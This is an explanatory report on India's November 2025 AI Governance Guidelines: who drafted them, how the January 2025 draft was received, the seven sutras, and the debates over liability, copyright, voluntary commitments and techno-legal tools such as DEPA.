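# India's AI Governance Guidelines and the committee that drafted them

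## Who wrote India's AI governance guidelines?

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a non-binding framework for developing and using artificial intelligence in India. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published them on 5 November 2025. An eleven-member committee drafted them under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The committee revised an earlier group's report, which MeitY had released for public comment in January 2025.

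MeitY, the central government's ministry for information technology and digital policy, commissioned both documents. Two other parts of the government were also involved, the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) and the IndiaAI Mission. The PSA is the government's chief science adviser, a post Ajay Kumar Sood held when both documents appeared. The IndiaAI Mission is a government programme that funds computing power, datasets, models, skills, start-ups and AI safety work. It began in March 2024 with an outlay of Rs 10,372 crore, or about 104 billion rupees, according to The Federal's *Indias AI governance guidelines*. MeitY issued the Guidelines under the Mission, which has a "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar.

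### From advisory group to published text

The process began in 2023 with an advisory group, under the PSA, tasked with developing an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". Before the 2024 general election, Mishra reported in *Artificial intelligence framework on the anvil, brainstorming begins* that the group included ministries, academics, industry associations such as Nasscom (the trade body of India's software industry) and think tanks such as iSPIRT (which works on behalf of Indian software product companies). Mishra expected a dedicated regulation, or at least a comprehensive framework, to follow the election. The government told Parliament that the group's mandate was to promote innovation and ensure adequate guardrails.

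A subcommittee wrote the guidelines. According to CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, a list that Ravindran's own research centre publishes, MeitY constituted the subcommittee on 9 November 2023 to analyse gaps and recommend a comprehensive framework for governing AI. According to Annexure 1 of MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the PSA's group set it up. The difference matters little, since CeRAI lists the subcommittee under both offices. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a US-India business group, gives the November date for the advisory group instead. This looks like a mistake, because both CeRAI and Hindustan Times (2025) give that date for the subcommittee.

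The subcommittee's report (the January draft) relied on existing law and coordination between ministries. It had taken shape by October 2024, when Hindustan Times reported on its contents. MeitY published it in the first full week of January 2025 and set a comment deadline of 27 January. The ministry then extended the deadline to 27 February, according to IndiaAI.

The number of responses is less clear. On 19 March, Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, told the lower house of parliament that the ministry had received "more than 100 suggestions" (Nagar, 2025, *Public consultation on ‘AI Governance Guidelines Development’ completed, over 100 suggestions received*). Eight months later, MeitY reported in the Guidelines that it had received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. The consultation had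 closed almost three weeks before Prasada spoke, so late submissions should not explain the difference. The two figures may count different things, but neither comes with an explanation.

In July 2025 MeitY formed the drafting committee to review this feedback and write the final text. The official reason for forming a second committee, instead of having the first revise its own report, was the rapid evolution of AI and the need to review the responses and refine the text. Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY who also runs the IndiaAI Mission, gave this reason at the launch, as quoted in the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The committee took about four months. Sood formally unveiled the guidelines on 5 November, as the government prepared to host the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

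By then the "regulatory framework" of 2023 had become a set of guidelines. Ravindran said at the launch that the drafters had avoided calling the document regulation because they did not want people to see it as something that "throttles AI adoption in India", according to LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), which reproduces a report from The Hindu.

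MeitY launched the document with a preface by Sood and a foreword by S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant. But Matthan (2025), a committee member, stressed in the newspaper column *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the text contains the committee's recommendations, which the government may review and carry out as it thinks appropriate.

### Who chaired which group

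Published accounts appear to conflict on who chaired the subcommittee. Hindustan Times and USISPF both name Ravindran. The Hindu's report names Sood as head of the "broader group" that worked on the earlier framework, and mentions Ravindran only as head of the July 2025 committee.

These accounts describe two levels of the same structure. IndiaAI confirms that the PSA, Sood, chaired the advisory group. CeRAI lists Ravindran as an ordinary member of that group and as chairman of the subcommittee under it. Ravindran chaired both bodies that wrote the texts.

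In Annexure 1, MeitY names three members of the subcommittee (Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma) but does not identify a chair or give a full list. Hindustan Times, USISPF and IndiaAI do not supply the missing names. All three later joined the drafting committee, so at least three of its eleven members were revising a report they had helped to produce.

### The drafting committee

MeitY's list of the drafting committee, in Annexure 1, gives these names and posts:

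| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Balaraman Ravindran (chair) | Professor at IIT Madras |
| Abhishek Singh | Additional secretary at MeitY |
| Debjani Ghosh | Distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog |
| Kalika Bali | Adviser to IndiaAI on safe and trusted AI |
| Rahul Matthan | Partner at the law firm Trilegal |
| Amlan Mohanty | Non-resident fellow at NITI Aayog |
| Sharad Sharma | Co-founder of iSPIRT |
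| Kavita Bhatia | Scientist G at MeitY and chief operating officer of IndiaAI |
| Abhishek Aggarwal | Scientist D at MeitY |
| Avinash Agarwal | Deputy director general at the Department of Telecommunications |
| Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan | Deputy general manager at IndiaAI |

The annexure also lists an invitee member, a member convenor and a lead writer among the ten people other than the chair. The government's press release lists the same eleven names but omits those three roles.

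The two lists describe Kalika Bali differently. The Guidelines list Bali as an adviser to IndiaAI on safe and trusted AI, while the press release gives Bali's position as senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. Neither document rules out that Bali holds both positions, but a reader of the Guidelines alone would not learn that the committee included a researcher from a large AI company.

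Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the members as coming from government, academia and industry. Seven of the eleven came from government. Five worked for MeitY, the Department of Telecommunications or IndiaAI, and two were fellows of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The other four were Ravindran from a public university, Matthan from a commercial law firm, Sharma from iSPIRT, and Bali. These categories overlap slightly, since Ghosh was president of Nasscom before joining NITI Aayog. Neither list shows any member affiliated with a digital-rights organisation, a consumer group or a trade union.

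Four of the eleven members had also just worked together on another set of AI principles. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, had appointed a committee on the responsible use of AI in finance, known as FREE-AI and led by Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay. Independent Directors Databank (2025) lists Ghosh, Ravindran, Singh and Matthan among its members. The FREE-AI report came out in August 2025, while the drafting committee was at work. The drafting committee adapted the report's seven principles, or sutras, for the whole economy.

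### The terms of reference

MeitY prints one set of terms of reference for both the subcommittee and the drafting committee. It has five items:

1. Recommend a governance framework that promotes innovation and the adoption of AI while mitigating risks to individuals and society.
2. Present a rationale for India's approach, drawing on local factors.
3. Create a foundation of trust, so that future AI development supports the growth, resilience and sustainability of India's digital ecosystem.
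4. Provide practical guidelines for industry, to promote ease of doing business and the global competitiveness of Indian firms.
5. Provide guiding principles for sectoral agencies and regulators, to help them decide on AI governance in their own domains.

The first item includes reducing risk to people while adoption grows. The fourth has a commercial purpose, and its phrase "ease of doing business" is standard in Indian economic policy for cutting the cost and delay of dealing with the state. None of the five items requires the committee to draft a law, and none mentions rights. The fifth assumes that existing regulators will keep making decisions in their own fields, so a single new AI regulator would have been an odd answer to the brief.

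The terms left room for stricter proposals, because a committee could read "mitigating the risks" as a reason for binding duties. But anyone arguing for such duties would have had to reconcile them with the instruction to make business easier.

### Ravindran's background

Ravindran is a technical researcher by training, with more than three decades in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. According to IIT Madras, Ravindran heads its Department of Data Science and AI and is the founding head of its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI, and Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI. CeRAI is the most relevant here because it publishes policy work, including research that the Guidelines cite.

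Ravindran had also advised government in India on AI for years before the Guidelines. An earlier PSA, K. Vijay Raghavan, started a task force on cybersecurity and AI. Ravindran chaired it, and it published a report on building domestic security tools. SeedToScale's biographical note *Balaraman Ravindran* also lists Ravindran as a member of the government's task force on defence uses of AI and co-chair of a committee that suggested rules for AI in financial markets. At state level, Ravindran sat on Telangana's working committee on responsible AI.

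Ravindran also served on MeitY's committee on deepfakes, which worked under different instructions from the two guidelines committees. A court had ordered the government to appoint the deepfake committee's members within a week. The court told the committee to study the laws of other jurisdictions, including the European Union, and to consult deepfake victims, online platforms and telecoms companies, according to CeRAI. The printed terms of reference for the Guidelines include no similar requirement to consult people harmed by AI, though the public consultation was open to them.

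Ravindran sits on the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, a Dutch government initiative, and represents India on the expert panel advising a British-led report on the safety of advanced AI. In February 2026, three months after the Guidelines appeared, the United Nations named Ravindran to its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. A MeitY (2026) order of 13 April put Ravindran on the expert committee that now advises the Indian government on AI policy.

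### Members' own work in the reference list

The Guidelines end with 51 numbered references, several of them to work by the people who wrote the document. Mohanty appears most often, with a commentary on computing capacity and a co-written paper on Indian AI regulation, both from the think tank Carnegie India, and a newspaper article reporting Mohanty's call for an India-specific risk framework. The Guidelines also twice cite a paper on self-regulation that Ravindran's centre published in April 2025. In that paper, Mohanty described companies' voluntary efforts as increasingly significant worldwide and wrote that the Indian government strongly supported self-regulation because it fitted the aim of AI-driven growth.

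Matthan has two entries, including a co-written explainer on digital public infrastructure, the Indian term for shared state-backed systems such as digital identity and payments. Agarwal has two papers with Manisha Nene, one on reporting AI incidents and one on a layered model of regulation, standards and certification. Ravindran has one entry, a framework for AI incident reporting written with Geetha Raju, which was still unpublished when the Guidelines came out.

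The references also include a set of questions and answers from Sharma's organisation, iSPIRT, on "techno-legal" regulation, which builds legal requirements into the design of technical systems so that the systems help enforce them. It is dated 3 September 2025, after the drafting committee had begun its work and about two months before the guidelines were published. Most of the other references are to outside sources, including the OECD, the research institute RAND, Indian legal scholars and press reports.

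## What did the January 2025 draft propose, and how was it received?

The January draft was mainly a plan for organising government, with few new duties for companies. The subcommittee wanted regulators to check how well existing sectoral laws applied to AI before anyone considered new ones. It recommended a coordinating committee of ministries and regulators, a technical secretariat to support it, a database of AI incidents, and voluntary transparency commitments from industry. It also wanted a sub-group to work on the Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act).

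Several digital-rights groups, academics and trade associations published or summarised their comments. MeitY later counted more than 2,500 submissions, so these comments do not show how opinion divided overall. SFLC.in, a digital-rights legal organisation, welcomed the consultation and sent recommendations. Other respondents disagreed with the subcommittee, and often with one another, on almost every part of the draft.

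### Principles and method

According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the subcommittee took its principles largely from those released in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The subcommittee also described the principles of NITI Aayog and Nasscom as "a good baseline from government and industry". Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues (2025) quote this description in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, a joint submission from an Indian law school and a Swiss consultancy.

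The list included transparency; fairness; privacy and security; "safety, reliability and robustness"; human-centred values and "do no harm"; inclusive and sustainable innovation; and "digital by design governance". The subcommittee used the last phrase to mean that regulators should use technology alongside legal orders to oversee AI.

The subcommittee declined to define AI because it thought a rigid definition would not suit future regulation. It also doubted that regulators could classify systems by computing power or quantity of data alone, because the risk depends on where a system is used. As a starting point, it preferred activity-based regulation, in which duties depend on the sector of use, to entity-based regulation, in which a company needs a licence or authorisation.

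Sridhar (2025), a legal academic in Chennai, argued in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* that these choices were hard to reconcile. Britain had proposed principles without a statute, to leave room for innovation, while the European Union's AI Act attaches legal obligations to particular uses. The subcommittee borrowed from both models without making clear which legal instrument it had in mind. Sridhar still found the draft stricter in places than the "light-touch" approach the government had advocated, because the subcommittee repeatedly named minimising harm as the core aim of regulation.

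Respondents disagreed about the principles. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called several of them "broad and undefined" and saw little value in general principles without evidence about specific uses. Access Now (2025), an international digital-rights organisation, strongly supported the list and proposed additions, including information about training data, channels for users and researchers to report errors, and environmental impact assessments.

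Two other respondents questioned where the principles came from. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, noted that the OECD principles come from regions with higher literacy and better internet access, and warned that a digital-first approach to governance could exclude many Indians. It asked for a worldwide survey of principles to find those most important for India. Dadhich and colleagues wanted India to write principles for the Global South instead of adopting those of richer countries. The final text switched to an Indian list, the Reserve Bank committee's seven sutras.

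Dadhich and colleagues also asked for tiers of risk like the four in the EU's AI Act, which run from minimal to unacceptable. Without tiers, they argued, the same rules could be too lenient for biometric surveillance and too strict for a chatbot. They wanted consumer products, which process more personal data, to be treated separately from products sold between businesses, where contracts could settle most questions of liability. Their argument for tiers is stronger for surveillance than for chatbots, because the draft relied on voluntary commitments and already favoured regulation by type of use.

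### Gaps in existing law

The subcommittee reviewed existing law on deepfakes, cybersecurity, copyright, biased AI systems and market dominance. It generally proposed helping regulators enforce the laws they had, partly with technical tools. For example, it suggested giving each participant in an AI supply chain a permanent, unique identity and recording what each one did, so that liability could pass along the chain. It modelled this idea on "consent artefacts", a tool MeitY had already proposed in its electronic consent framework.

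Dadhich and colleagues objected that consent artefacts were not designed to identify every participant in a chain, and warned that using them this way could harm data privacy and security. Access Now focused on deepfakes, for which the subcommittee had cited traceability as one useful tool. End-to-end encrypted messaging services cannot track chains of messages without changing their basic design, so Access Now asked MeitY to exempt them. It suggested better reporting channels and ways for users to check where a file came from.

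Other respondents doubted that technical tools would be enough. The Internet Governance Project argued that watermarks, platform labels and fact-checking might not be sufficient against bias or misuse. The Centre for Internet & Society pointed to a programme in Andhra Pradesh that put land records on a blockchain. The programme had some success but also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The centre therefore asked MeitY to map existing laws and regulators' capacity before extending the techno-legal approach to all forms of governance.

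The subcommittee wanted new frameworks to address bias. The Internet Governance Project disagreed, because gender discrimination is already illegal in India and a victim could challenge an AI system under existing law. But the victim would have to prove that the system discriminated, which transparency and audit requirements are meant to make easier.

Sridhar found a larger omission in the treatment of personal data. The subcommittee did not consider the use of personal data to train AI models, and it mentioned data-protection law only briefly, when discussing cybersecurity. The gap was surprising because MeitY had released its draft rules under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act shortly before it released the document.

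The Centre for Internet & Society observed that if the Digital India Act replaced the IT Act, the subcommittee would have to redo much of its work on the IT Act and on cybersecurity. But in the month the draft was released, MeitY's S. Krishnan said the ministry was in no hurry to take the new Act forward.

### Copyright

The most detailed legal disagreement was over copyright. Developers usually copy large numbers of works to train a model. The subcommittee wrote that doing so without the owners' approval can infringe copyright. It read the research exception in India's Copyright Act as extremely narrow, covering a person's private, non-commercial research but not commercial research or research by non-profit institutions. The subcommittee asked whether the law should allow training on copyrighted data without each owner's approval, and under what safeguards, but left the answers to policymakers.

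The Centre for Internet & Society called the presumption of infringement "premature and unfounded". It argued that training does not use a work for its expression, and that the fair-dealing clause is more open-ended than the other exceptions in the same section of the Act. It asked lawmakers to develop exceptions suited to different kinds of work and public purposes, particularly if India wanted its own foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks).

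Dadhich and colleagues were more concerned that the subcommittee had failed to propose a remedy than with its reading of the law. They noted that developers in the EU can mine publicly available works unless the owners opt out, and argued that Indian developers were at a disadvantage without a similar rule. They suggested that MeitY adopt either a similar opt-out system or a licensing scheme under which AI companies would pay reasonable fees. The Internet Governance Project preferred to leave more to private agreements, since companies were already signing licences for training data.

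These proposals would distribute money and control differently. A broad exception would let developers train for free, an opt-out would leave it to each owner to object, and a licensing scheme would require developers to pay. The subcommittee's questions could have led to any of these results.

### A committee, a secretariat and a database

The subcommittee's main institutional proposal was that MeitY and the PSA set up an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee or Governance Group. It would bring together authorities that had been examining AI separately. Storyboard18 reported that it was to be permanent. The PSA might chair it, and its official members could come from MeitY, NITI Aayog, the standards bureau and other departments, as well as from regulators for banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and medical research.

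Outside members could represent AI developers, companies that deploy AI, data providers, end-users and the people whose data the systems use, but the wording did not guarantee any of these groups a seat. The subcommittee also advised against giving the committee or its secretariat a statutory basis at that stage, so neither would have had legal powers of its own.

The Technical Secretariat would sit within MeitY and do the continuing work of advising the committee, looking for gaps in oversight, and developing ways to measure and ensure accountability. Its staff could include MeitY officials, officers on loan from other departments and regulators, outside recruits, consultants, and experts from universities and industry.

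Respondents broadly accepted the need for coordination, and most of their concerns were about who would be involved. Access Now wanted the committee to take advice from academics, researchers and civil society. Dadhich and colleagues wanted these groups represented on the committee itself, along with Indian states with a good record in AI. The Centre for Internet & Society doubted that coordination inside government could manage AI risks on its own, because a credit-scoring system and a medical diagnosis system need different tests.

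Critics feared that the proposed secretariat could be open to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests it should oversee. The Centre for Internet & Society was most concerned about industry influence. It proposed capping the share of industry representatives, fully disclosing experts' affiliations and giving civil society places. Dadhich and colleagues worried at least as much about the government, which uses AI itself and has broad exemptions from data-protection law. They thought a secretariat under MeitY might be lenient with government projects or with large companies, at the expense of smaller firms. They proposed independent oversight by a body that included academics, civil society, industry and lawmakers.

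The secretariat would also set up the AI incident database, to collect evidence of actual harm in India. Public bodies that deployed AI would be the first to report to it, and private companies could report voluntarily. The subcommittee wanted to keep reports confidential and avoid punishing those who made them, so that organisations would share their mistakes. It suggested that CERT-In, the national cyber incident response agency, might run the database under the secretariat's guidance.

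The Centre for Internet & Society argued that this design had a practical weakness, because public bodies often deploy systems that others have built and may not understand them well enough to recognise a fault. It also objected that an incident database records harm only after it has happened. It asked for risk assessments before deployment, and suggested starting the database with risks that researchers and civil society had already identified.

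Commenters disagreed on whether India needed a new database. The Internet Governance Project advised MeitY to draw on existing international ones. Dadhich and colleagues accepted a national database but wanted a definition of an incident, standard reporting procedures and perhaps colour-coded levels of urgency. They also warned that a company might have to report the same event to several regulators.

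The Centre for Internet & Society wanted to open the database to research institutions and civil society organisations, and Access Now asked for public scrutiny and regular reviews. Both requests are hard to reconcile with the promise of confidentiality. MeitY could have published anonymised summaries, but even these might identify the organisation involved when only a few public bodies use a particular system.

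### Voluntary commitments or enforceable rules

The subcommittee wanted the secretariat to negotiate transparency commitments with industry, beginning with a review of what companies already disclosed in documents such as transparency reports and model cards, which briefly describe a model and its limits. Companies could also commit to outside peer review, checks on data quality and security assessments. Baseline commitments would apply to powerful or widely used systems. The subcommittee valued the flexibility of this approach, which let companies choose measures they could carry out.

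The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), an Indian digital-rights organisation, asked for a framework anchored in the constitution. It later wrote in The Wire that its submissions had sought an enforceable, rights-based model rather than one that relied mainly on voluntary ethics. Sridhar similarly argued that voluntary commitments give citizens no effective claim against a company and that a company can meet them with the bare minimum.

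Access Now made the more limited request that disclosure be mandatory for government bodies and that industry groups consult other interested parties before settling their own commitments. The Centre for Internet & Society praised the subcommittee for extending transparency to the government, including law enforcement, but also wanted audits. In its 2024 survey on AI in Indian healthcare, 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies said they audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. This suggests that some kinds of audit are practical, though it is much easier to check how a hospital protects its data than whether a diagnostic model is accurate or fair.

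The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group representing companies such as Microsoft, Adobe and IBM, supported a risk-based framework. But it warned that broad voluntary commitments could create ambiguity without clearly defined responsibilities, as Sur (2025) reported in *BSA Supports Risk-Based Framework, Raises Concerns About Broad Voluntary Commitments*. BSA and the Internet Freedom Foundation were both unhappy with the voluntary commitments, but defining responsibilities more clearly would have met BSA's concern without making the commitments enforceable.

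The trade body Nasscom asked MeitY to avoid prescriptive frameworks, support innovation and concentrate on "real and observable harms", according to its *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2025). The Centre for Internet & Society instead wanted risks assessed before any harm occurred. The Internet Governance Project took a position between them. It thought a general scheme of self-regulation for "AI" would fail, and that high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis might need the same review as other medical technologies, while private companies could take the lead elsewhere.

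Nasscom also complained that the draft was out of date. It understood that the subcommittee had finished the report in early 2024, about a year before publication, and so had missed recent developments in AI abroad. The government later gave a similar reason for forming a second committee.

The final text was closer to Nasscom's position on the central dispute. MeitY kept the framework non-binding, despite the Internet Freedom Foundation's request for enforceable standards, and adopted the principle-based approach that Nasscom preferred. Two days after publication, Nasscom praised the Guidelines for choosing coordination over control, according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025).

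## What do the November 2025 Guidelines ask of companies and regulators?

The Guidelines ask companies to obey existing law, adopt voluntary safeguards, publish reports on the risks of their systems and give people a way to complain. They ask regulators to enforce the laws of their own sectors and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless the regulators consider them necessary. The Guidelines are not themselves binding, and their recommendations have legal force only where they restate existing duties or the government later writes them into law.

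### The seven sutras

The committee took its seven sutras (Sanskrit for "threads") from the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025). Matthan wrote that the drafting committee agreed unanimously to use them and modified them slightly.

| Sutra | What the drafting committee means by it |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | People can trust the technology, the companies building it, its supervisors and its users |
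| People First | Humans oversee AI systems and keep final control "as far as possible" |
| Innovation over Restraint | Responsible innovation comes before caution, other things being equal |
| Fairness & Equity | Developers design and test systems to avoid bias and discrimination |
| Accountability | Responsibility depends on a company's function, the risk of harm and due diligence |
| Understandable by Design | Users and regulators get clear explanations, as far as is technically feasible |
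| Safety, Resilience & Sustainability | Systems are robust, give early warning of faults and use resources efficiently |

At least one modification was significant. The RBI's committee held any firm that deploys AI fully accountable for the results, however automated the system, whereas the drafting committee divides responsibility among the companies involved. This suits an economy in which one company trains a model and another sells a product built on it, but leaves injured people less sure whom to pursue. The drafting committee also went further on explanations than the RBI's, which had asked only that firms deploying AI understand the AI's outcomes.

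The third sutra is the most disputed. Both committees used the same sentence: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this means that a regulator choosing between two otherwise equal options should pick the one that favours innovation. If that option is more dangerous, other things are not equal and the sentence does not apply.

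The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) read the sutra more broadly. In *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, published in The Wire in November 2025, the IFF argued that the sutra in effect creates a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain. It feared that people who depend on the state for essential services would become test subjects.

The condition does not remove this worry, because regulators often cannot tell in advance whether two options are equally risky, and the committee does not specify who has to show that they are. The Guidelines advise regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy" requirements but to give priority to "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". Because this includes threats, regulators can act before anyone is hurt. Matthan welcomed the "pro-innovation tilt" of the principles, so at least one of the drafters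 agrees with IFF that they favour innovation.

### The case against a separate AI law

The committee argues that India should govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Each sector's regulator already knows those uses, so the RBI, for instance, would deal with AI in banking. Many of the harms AI can cause are already illegal. Impersonating someone with a deepfake, for example, may break both the IT Act and the criminal code. The committee therefore wants regulators to enforce existing laws promptly and the government to amend them where they fall short.

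The Guidelines give one example of a possible gap in the law. India restricts prenatal testing to prevent sex-selective abortion, but an AI model that analyses radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. The committee wants the government to review the relevant Act with this in mind.

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given "the current assessment of risks". It kept new laws as a long-term option in its action plan, and the government changed its position in 2026.

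MeitY's S. Krishnan defended the original choice as a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", as quoted in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025). In December 2025 Jitin Prasada told the upper house of parliament that the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. He also confirmed that they create no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Because the Guidelines are non-binding, they cannot forbid a deployment, so Prasada's first statement is true only where an existing law already restricts the system.

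### Testing the argument on a biased hiring tool

In Annexure 4, the committee lists four Acts that could apply if an employer's recruitment software rejects a qualified applicant because of a bias learned from past hiring decisions. It does not explain whom each Act protects or how a claim would work, so the table below gives this report's own analysis.

| Act | Who could rely on it | Likely difficulty |
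|---|---|---|
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 | Applicants with disabilities | The explicit ban on job discrimination applies to government employers; private employers have more general duties |
| Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 | Transgender applicants | The ban covers recruitment, but the Act's criminal penalties do not clearly extend to a refusal to hire |
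| Code on Wages, 2019 | Applicants rejected because of their sex | The recruitment rule is limited to the same work or work of a similar nature |
| Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989 | Members of those castes and tribes | This is a criminal law, and prosecutors would have to connect a listed offence to a person when software did the filtering |

If a private employer rejects an applicant because of religion, age or home region, the applicant may have no remedy under any of the four Acts. The same is true of an applicant rejected for belonging to the "Other Backward Classes", a large official category of disadvantaged castes outside the Scheduled Castes. The Constitution prohibits several of these kinds of discrimination in government jobs, but its guarantees do not generally bind private companies. The committee calls its list illustrative, so another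 law might help. Still, its fairness sutra covers discrimination against "anyone", which is broader than the protection these Acts give.

Even an applicant covered by one of the Acts has to show that the software was biased, and the employer and vendor hold most of the evidence. IFF wanted mandatory tests for unequal effects on protected groups, as well as rights that people could enforce against private companies. It also wanted protection against proxy discrimination, in which a system uses something like a surname or postcode in place of caste or religion.

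It is also unclear which regulator would act. The committee's illustrative list of responsible bodies includes regulators for banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and medical research, but not the labour ministry. Enforcement through sector regulators is most convincing in fields like banking, which already have a strong supervisor.

### Liability

The committee recommends "graded" liability, under which a company's responsibility depends on the function it performs, the level of risk and the care it takes. In the hiring case, the employer and the vendor could share responsibility. The committee does not suggest how to divide it, and Sinha called the document "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability.

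The RBI's committee had been more specific. Banks would always have to compensate customers for losses, but if a bank had followed safeguards such as audits and incident reporting, its supervisor would normally let it correct a first failure before taking full action. This leniency would not cover repeated breaches or gross negligence.

The Guidelines cite the RBI committee's tolerance for one-off errors but do not repeat its rule that customers must be compensated. They call the rule of law "paramount" and leave enforcement strategy to each regulator. A regulator outside finance could therefore adopt the leniency without requiring compensation, which makes the approach less protective there.

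A separate question is whether AI companies can use the immunity in section 79 of the IT Act, which protects intermediaries from liability for other people's unlawful content. To qualify, an intermediary must not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the content. The Act defines intermediaries broadly, to include telecoms companies, search engines and cyber cafes.

A chatbot or image generator produces new content in response to a prompt, so it does more than carry someone else's. In the committee's view, the immunity does not appear to cover many systems that generate or modify content, though a company might reply that the user initiates everything by writing the prompt. The committee therefore wants the government to amend the Act to define the roles and duties of developers, deployers and users. Losing immunity would not automatically make a company liable, since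 a claimant would still have to show that the output broke a law.

### Copyright and the trade department's reply

The drafting committee agreed with the January draft that India's copyright exception for research is too narrow for much AI training. It suggested a "balanced approach" that would allow text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works) while protecting copyright holders. It left the details to a committee that the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) had formed in April 2025.

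A month later the DPIIT committee chose a different solution. Its working paper of 8 December 2025 rejected a text-and-data-mining exception for commercial use, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Developers would have a right to train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and owners could not refuse, but developers would have to pay royalties set under the law. *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, presents this as a compromise between the free exception that large technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators preferred.

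In 2026 the Delhi High Court took a third view when it refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim order in its case against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the decision as the first in India to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright. *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* (Thyagarajan) reported that the court disagreed with the DPIIT paper and thought that developing language models would become unviable if developers needed licences from multiple sources. That objection applies more strongly to individual licences than to a single blanket licence.

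Verma, in *Has “private use” become an AI safe harbour?*, considered the court's preliminary reading of the existing "private use" exception more important. That reading was broad enough to include commercial AI training, whereas MeitY's subcommittee and its drafting committee had both read the exception much more narrowly. If the court's reading survives a final ruling, developers may not need a new exception or a compulsory licence.

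The DPIIT committee promised a second paper by February 2026. It was still not ready in early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Voluntary measures and their incentives

The committee relies mainly on voluntary measures for risks that existing law does not cover. Companies could adopt internal principles, follow technical standards, join collective commitments or submit to audits. A low-risk product might need only a transparency report and a complaints channel, while one used in health or finance might need more.

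The committee proposes four incentives:

- access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products with some legal immunity
- public recognition, such as government certificates or ratings
- technical help and toolkits
- venture capital for firms that innovate responsibly

The government could provide the first three itself. The committee does not explain who would steer venture capital, or how investors would judge responsibility.

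The committee also expects outside pressure to help. Companies would publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Competitors and civil society would watch for broken promises, and regulators or parliamentary committees could question firms. The committee said that MeitY "may" publish a schedule for compliance within 9 to 12 months. IFF described this as a trial period, after which MeitY would consider making some measures mandatory if the voluntary ones had failed. But the committee sets no date or test for such a change, although it expects some measures to become mandatory as the industry matures.

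Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, argued that voluntary commitments need a competitive market, because customers can punish a careless company only if they have alternatives. Malhotra, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, cited a study by India's competition authority that found a handful of large companies dominating several levels of the AI industry. Malhotra also pointed to AI companies' pledges to the White House. A 2024 assessment by MIT Technology Review found that these pledges had increased red-teaming and watermarking but done little for consumer protection or the environment.

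Mohanty, one of the drafters, defended the approach in an interview with the German broadcaster DW, saying that self-regulation gives developers more freedom to innovate than the EU's strict obligations do. Nasscom had also praised the Guidelines for favouring coordination. Neither argument deals with Malhotra's point about market power. The committee's better answer is that voluntary schemes can supply evidence for binding rules later, although companies would first have to publish evidence that reflects badly on them.

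### DEPA and the techno-legal approach

The committee's main example of the techno-legal approach is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system that began in finance. DEPA lets organisations share a person's data using digital consent tokens, so the system itself checks for permission. "DEPA for AI Training" would apply the idea to the data developers use to build models. It would add privacy protections when data enters training and make the use of personal data easier to audit.

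The committee acknowledges that privacy-enhancing techniques can make a model perform worse on some benchmarks, and that DEPA has little influence over what a model does once training ends. In the hiring case, DEPA could help show that a developer had permission to use people's employment records, but not whether the finished software treats applicants fairly. The committee therefore recommends algorithmic audits, transparency frameworks and sector-specific rules for sensitive uses alongside DEPA.

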